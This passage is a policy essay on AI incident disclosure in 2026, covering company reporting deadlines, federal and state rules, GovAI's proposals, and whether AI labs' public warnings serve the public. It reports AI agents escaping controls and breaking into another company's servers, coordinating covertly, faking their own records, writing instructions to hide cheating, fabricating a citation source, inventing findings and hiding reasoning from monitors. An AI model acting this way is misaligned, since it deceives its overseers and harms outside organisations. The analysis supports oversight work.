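The six published cases give an idea of how much faster this would be. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered one on 9 August, one on 9 July and at least three on 25 May. Publication on 16 September came 38, 69 and 114 days after those dates. If the 9 August case had needed a minor investigation and OpenAI had counted from the day of discovery, publication would have been due by 25 August, about three weeks earlier. The oldest of the six incidents took place in October 2025, which again shows how long it can take for anyone at the company to notice.

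ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and often delayed until it could collect several cases in one report or include them in a system card. OpenAI now intends to publish even when it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour. This seems safe for most of the six cases, such as one in which a model couldn't find a web page to cite for an answer about lakes, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.

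One case carried a slight information hazard. An unreleased model had written instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI's rules and hide its cheating, and the company published some of the wording. Such text resembles a jailbreak, but the published passage is probably too generic to help anyone.

The biggest gap is that complex cases have no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the Hugging Face attack would have counted as a complex case. OpenAI therefore has a deadline when a model misleads a user about lakes, but not when its agents break into another company. Complex cases take longer to understand, but that only justifies a later deadline for the full report. The framework could still set a short deadline for telling the people affected.

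OpenAI also warns that its reports describe individual instances and don't show how often models misbehave. Readers could better judge the frequency if the company published how many cases employees had flagged, how many it had investigated and how many it had decided to keep private.

The company returned to the subject on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it handles danger from training to release. The document treats incident response and disclosure as part of managing risk, alongside isolating models during research and monitoring them in use. Disclosure fits better here than in a communications policy, because the facts a victim needs come from the same logs and alerts that staff use to contain a model.

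### Washington asks for immediate disclosure

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had announced days earlier, responded quickly to Anthropic's October disclosures. According to Hoefer, it told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

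"Immediately" is hard to apply unless it's clear when the clock starts. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic could reasonably say it gave notice soon after finding the tip, while the police could reasonably say they waited about two months. A rule that counts from discovery also gives a company some reason not to look very hard, so it needs a second rule about monitoring to keep discovery from depending on whether the company decides to search its old logs.

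The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices that cover some of this. The practices deal with incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. Hoefer summarises the main definitions.

A "super intelligence control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either the limits its operator had set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases where the main cause is an outsider manipulating the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. The visa applications seem to fit well because nobody hacked the model, and it left a practice exercise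 for a live government website.

The agencies distinguish this from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as in the Hugging Face incident, where agents escaped OpenAI's controls and broke into another organization's servers.

The practices also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can report incidents and near misses to all three agencies. They should also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

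On these definitions, what OpenAI's staff saw in late May was probably already reportable. Agents that were supposed to work alone and offline were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. This was at least a near miss, and an agency that received a report might have asked whether OpenAI had stopped the behaviour. But the practices are voluntary, and someone at OpenAI would still have had to recognise the significance of what the team had seen.

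### What the law requires, and why California's rule didn't apply

Two laws already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and both give the report to a regulator.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | EU regulators | Five days after learning of a security breach, 15 after learning of serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | State regulators | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
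| OpenAI's framework | The public | Six or 12 business days, with none for complex cases |
| Super Intelligence Force | Federal officials, through a process still in design | Immediately |

The EU's five-day limit is the strictest numerical deadline that would suit a break-in. It didn't apply in Australia, but OpenAI would have missed it there. Even if the company had found the Medicare breach on 31 August, the five days would have run out on 5 September, and it didn't write until 10 September. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident.

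The Code works less well for incidents that do no obvious damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' posts is neither clearly a security breach nor serious harm.

California's deadlines, which Fortune (2026) summarises, apply only after an incident has passed a high threshold. State officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not reach it, according to GovAI. The likely reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

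- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

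OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, but they injured nobody, and their attack fell far short of the harm that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. The law also might not cover an attack on a hospital's computers if the staff kept every patient safe.

The incident fits the deception category most closely. METR found that some agents had worked out how to fake parts of their own records, and the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. One could argue that agents able to do this at a well-defended company show a materially higher catastrophic risk. But "materially" is vague enough for officials to disagree, and OpenAI's view that the incident was a "warning shot" doesn't settle whether it meets the legal standard.

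A threshold based on injuries makes sense for a 24-hour emergency call, but it is a poor way to choose which incidents to learn from, because luck often decides whether anyone gets hurt. The agents in July happened to be looking for the answers to a test. With the same access and a different task, they could have done much more damage, and the lesson about OpenAI's controls would have been the same.

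California investigated the Hugging Face attack even though it fell below the threshold. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened the investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks. A subpoena can get more information from a company than a short incident report would, but officials have to know that something happened before they can issue one.

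### GovAI's proposed repairs

GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the United States and the EU. The two that would most directly address what went wrong in 2026 are to require reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and use inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face and every Anthropic case in the table came from testing, so reporting rules aimed at released products would miss many of the important incidents.

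Near-miss reports would be far more numerous, and regulators could receive more than they can read, as open-source maintainers already have from AI companies. Raw counts could also mislead, since a company with ten near misses in a million test runs is doing much better than one with ten in a thousand. Regulators would need the number of runs as well, and probably a short standard form.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR's work at OpenAI was voluntary. An investigator with legal powers could have asked about events outside the period OpenAI chose.

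The proposals on attribution and data are more technical. Attribution means being able to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face spent days responding to an intruder it couldn't identify, and a reliable marker of the agent's origin might have let it contact OpenAI at once. The marker would have to be kept where the agents couldn't alter it, such as in network records.

GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must keep. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, it wiped the agents' message board as a side effect. OpenAI could still reconstruct the early messages from other records, but a company with poorer logs might have unknowingly destroyed the best evidence of what its agents were doing.

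The most contentious recommendation is to test safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. As Hoefer explains, a good incident report describes what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is just as useful to somebody suing the company. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to write less and report later, which safe harbours are meant to prevent.

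A broad safe harbour would be bad policy because a careless developer could escape the consequences of an attack by reporting it quickly. A narrower version could stop courts from using the report itself against the company while leaving it liable for the harm. Protection could also depend on speed, covering a company that told the victim within five days but not one that waited a month. GovAI proposes a pilot, which seems right given how little anyone knows about whether legal fear caused the delays. In the 2026 cases, slow detection and poor internal communication explain more of the delay than any legal concerns the companies have described.

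GovAI's remaining proposal is to require developers to plan how they will fix each failure, and to have someone check that they do it and pass the lessons on to other companies. The EU doesn't currently require developers to share those lessons routinely. If the lessons aren't shared, another developer may have to discover the same weakness for itself, even when the right regulator received the report on time.

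## Do companies' public warnings inform people or serve the companies?

AI companies report past incidents, but they also warn about what people might do with their models and what future models might do by themselves. These warnings are harder for outsiders to check than incident reports. Anthropic issued several between September and November 2026, the months around its stock market listing, when it had an interest in looking powerful and responsible.

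### Three views of the warnings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats warning people as part of the company's job. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that sharing detailed risk analyses with the public improves society's oversight of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that Anthropic does this even when people accuse it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture (bending rules to suit the companies they govern).

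The best argument for his view is that a developer often sees a danger before anyone else can. Social media companies can spot a propaganda campaign once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see someone using Claude to prepare it. The newsletter writer Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, thinks Amodei writes because he feels a genuine obligation, not to protect his market position. She may well be right, but even a sincere executive chooses which dangers to publicise, and readers don't learn about the others.

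Critics think the warnings mainly serve the companies. Since at least GPT-2, some have suspected that a developer calling its model dangerously powerful is also advertising that power to investors. Others think the companies want rules that favour them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that if only companies with large legal departments can follow the rules, the incumbents will get to write them and shut newcomers out. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

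Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, so a video start-up would probably be exempt. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would also let regulators block training runs and internal use, give developers no exemption from civil liability, and allow American states to go further than Congress. A company seeking lenient treatment would be unlikely to request these terms. But Amodei also wants export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. And a start-up that wanted to become a frontier developer would face the full cost of the rules with far less revenue to cover it. Le Pogam's complaint is therefore fair for future rivals, though not for most small companies.

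OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Its president, Greg Brockman, co-signed an essay in November calling for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also backs Leading the Future, a political fund that raised $140 million to support AI-friendly legislation, according to the opinion blog AI Central. His backing of the fund fits poorly with both a plan to bring in strict rules and the essay's call for limits.

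Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as military AI. This is a reasonable criticism of the speeches and essays, but it applies less to Anthropic's reports on misuse, which are largely about hacking, surveillance and propaganda that people have already attempted.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, think companies still tell the public too little. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's view that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how the companies themselves use their models. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Claude models that breached three organisations were also running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions.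 Readers learn little about risks like these from a system card that describes a protected public model.

The companies can reply that evaluators must switch off safeguards to measure a model's full ability, and that both companies disclosed doing so. That explains the practice, but the public learned of it only after the break-ins.

### Four tests

A warning can be true, good for business and incomplete all at once, so guessing at motives doesn't get very far. Four questions are more useful:

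- Can outsiders check the claim?
- Does the warning, or acting on it, cost the company anything?
- Does it report bad news about the company?
- Can defenders do anything with it?

If the warnings were mostly advertising, they would tend to flatter the company, require little sacrifice from it, be impossible to check and have little practical use. A warning that is bad news for the public, such as "our model is alarmingly good at hacking", may still be good news for shareholders. An admission like "we took two months to notice what our model had done" is bad news for both.

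| Warning | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to the company | Bad news about the company | Use to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's espionage report, November 2025 | Hardly | Some embarrassment | Some | Little |
| Anthropic's misuse report, September 2026 | In part | Some embarrassment, and restrictions on biology | Yes | Some |
| Anthropic's share prospectus, October 2026 | Hardly, but false statements carry legal risk | Possibly a lower share price | Yes | Little, though investors can act |
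| Amodei's essay, 30 November 2026 | Not yet | A delay of at least six weeks | A little | Little |
| OpenAI's essay, 30 November 2026 | Hardly | Release of commercially sensitive figures | A little | Little |

These questions can't reveal what a company has left out altogether, which is what worries Chan and Manning.

### The misuse reports

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work.

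Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Defenders can search their own records for these traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, domain names and the fingerprints of malicious files. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and the authorities. But an organisation that had not heard from Anthropic couldn't check whether the same hackers had been inside its network. Outside experts also couldn't compare the campaign with known groups' attacks, so they had to take the link to China largely on trust.

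Information hazards don't explain the omission very well, because the address of a server that hackers used in September doesn't help anyone else break in. Anthropic may have wanted to protect an investigation, but it had already banned the hackers' accounts, so the hackers knew they had been noticed. Attackers also change servers often, so a list of server addresses would soon have lost much of its value for blocking new attacks, but defenders could still have used it to search old logs.

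The estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work makes Claude look formidable, and only Anthropic had the records to support it. But Anthropic also wrote that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left that out.

Anthropic's 154-page report of September 2026 covers misuse that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. It gives defenders more information they can use. According to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, Anthropic included snippets of malicious code and of users' prompts, which other developers can look for on their own systems. It also described nine groups, from places including Russia, Iran, Africa and Europe, that ran networks of fake social media accounts.

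Anthropic also said that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but admitted that it "cannot make that same assurance" about today's models. It has therefore restricted a wide range of biological questions in newer models such as Claude Fable 5. Some of the people asking those questions are presumably legitimate researchers, so the restriction probably costs the company some business.

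One of the biological cases shows how little outsiders can check. Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, though it acknowledged that such work could also lead to better vaccines. People planning an attack don't usually apply for scientific funding, so the applicant may have been an ordinary researcher working on a controversial subject. Anthropic was fair to the applicant in not naming them, but without a name readers can't tell whether the block stopped a threat or hindered legitimate research.

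Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, and says it blocked all the malicious activity it identified. Neither statement shows how much it missed. The published cases could look the same whether it had caught 20 campaigns out of 25 or 20 out of 200.

The only case involving the newest Claude models was a large covert attempt at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. A copy without safeguards could be dangerous, but distillation also takes business from Anthropic, so the public warning is hard to separate from the commercial complaint.

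The report's timing has also attracted suspicion. It came out two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, while Anthropic was planning to sell shares. The company almost certainly didn't write 154 pages in two days, so Coxon's criticism doesn't explain why the report exists. The share sale could have influenced the report's tone or date, but Anthropic had been publishing such reports since March 2025.

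### The prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, on 26 October. In it, Anthropic said its models might develop so quickly that the company couldn't put adequate safety measures in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

A company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors, which makes a prospectus more trustworthy than an essay in some ways. But the risk of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a disclosed risk. The warning about runaway progress therefore shows only that Anthropic considers this possible. SecurityWeek also notes that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, which is much closer to marketing.

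Specific facts are better evidence than general statements of risk. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, found a specific fact in the section on risk factors, where Anthropic said it had "recently" delayed the pretraining of a new model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue.

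Five weeks later, Amodei's essay featured this delay prominently. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same fact as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards. That is a fair criticism of the publicity, but the earlier disclosure makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay. Even Tech Trenches believes the company delayed something, because a false statement would carry legal risk.

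### The essays of 30 November

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports more details from Amodei's essay. The delay would last at least six weeks, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. No security incident had caused it. The aim was now to improve the model's alignment as well as its security. Pretraining would start in January instead of November. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow.

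Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would cut its lead to seven weeks. The actual loss is probably smaller: *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic was also holding back the general release of some new models until it got better at detecting misuse, but it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

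The law Amodei wants would hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than acting alone would. It would require a developer that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one, except for safety work. If every company waited 90 days, a company that was 13 weeks ahead would still be 13 weeks ahead. Calling for the law is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, even if the law is a good idea. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants Congress to impose, and it lets the company decide which research counts as safety work.

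Outsiders can't yet check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. But METR's embedded evaluators could confirm the planned and actual start dates and whether Anthropic observed the 14-day wait, and publishing those dates would not help attackers.

The share price is no better a guide to the cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, but a large index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz concludes from the company's wider record that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

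A few hours later, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. They announced no new delay, but pointed out that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what they called a "real competitive cost". But AI Central quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot" by falling far behind, and its commercial products kept running throughout the pause.

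The essay contains a little bad news: models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wants the first limit to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

OpenAI suggests defining the limits by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, which falls to 5 if the chance rises to one in five. OpenAI decided to publish its own figures over time, although competitors might learn something from them.

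This is a real disclosure, but outsiders can't do much with it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so nobody else can verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The essay also doesn't propose where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) notes, somewhat sarcastically, that Altman is well placed to act on the problem. Altman's best answer is that OpenAI can't tell whether its rivals would slow down too. That is a reason to want shared standards, but it would be more persuasive if OpenAI had said what it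 would do on its own until others agreed.

### Models the public can't use

A week before the essays, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their newest internal models. Its sources, more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates, said that some models had become difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Some of the sources wanted the companies to stop training new models.

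The companies confirmed much less. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic mentioned the delay to pretraining and said it might hold models back even at a cost, adding that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Neither confirmed that it had a model it couldn't control. Exame (2026) stresses that neither had announced a general halt, and OpenAI released versions of GPT-6.2 that same month.

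With so many sources, it is hard to doubt that the debate is real. But their number doesn't show how many employees share the fears, and if several sources heard about the same test from the same colleague, their accounts are only one piece of evidence. The sources' anonymity is understandable after OpenAI fired three employees in a dispute over sensitive information, but it means nobody can ask them what they saw. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the public deserved to hear from them directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

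Outsiders have better evidence of what these models can do than of how dangerous they are. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Exame reports that volunteers who maintain proof-checking software said they had verified it. Nobody has similarly verified the claim that a model hid its reasoning. The public can therefore confirm the achievement that makes Anthropic look good, but not the failures that would worry people. This is the best evidence for Chan and Manning's view and also gives some support to critics who see the publicity as advertising.

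Governments need enough detail to test a model or stop a company from using it. The public needs much less detail but still needs some, because voters choose the politicians who will write the rules, and internal models' mistakes have already harmed people outside the companies. The table suggests how companies could divide the information.

| Fact about an unreleased model | Who should know | What secrecy would protect |
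|---|---|---|
| It exists, and how it compares with released models | Public | A short commercial lead |
| What staff use it for, and with which safeguards | Public in outline, governments in detail | Weaknesses that an intruder could exploit |
| Whether it has caused incidents | Affected organisations first, then the public | Victims who have not yet made repairs |
| Results of dangerous-capability evaluations | Public for the overall result, governments in full | Details that could help someone cause harm |
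| How the company guards the weights | Governments and outside evaluators | The model itself, against theft |
| How the company trained it | Evaluators, where it affects the risk | Trade secrets |

A company that has already publicised a model's mathematical discoveries can't justify keeping quiet about its risks by arguing that even admitting the model exists is an idea hazard. Outsiders also don't know whether Anthropic has judged any of the models in Axios's reporting risky enough to trigger its 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis.

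A warning can also be useful without much detail. In early December, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz thought the situation was still unclear but told his readers to upgrade anyway, which they could do without knowing how anyone might break the old encryption. The joint appeal also did little to make any one company's model look stronger than another's.

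People have no equally simple precaution against a model that a company uses only internally. They can press for independent testing or a law, but to do that they need to know at least that the model exists, how risky the company thinks it is, and whether anyone else has checked. Anthropic disclosed its unreleased Model 2 in August, so it evidently doesn't think it is too dangerous to reveal that such a model exists.
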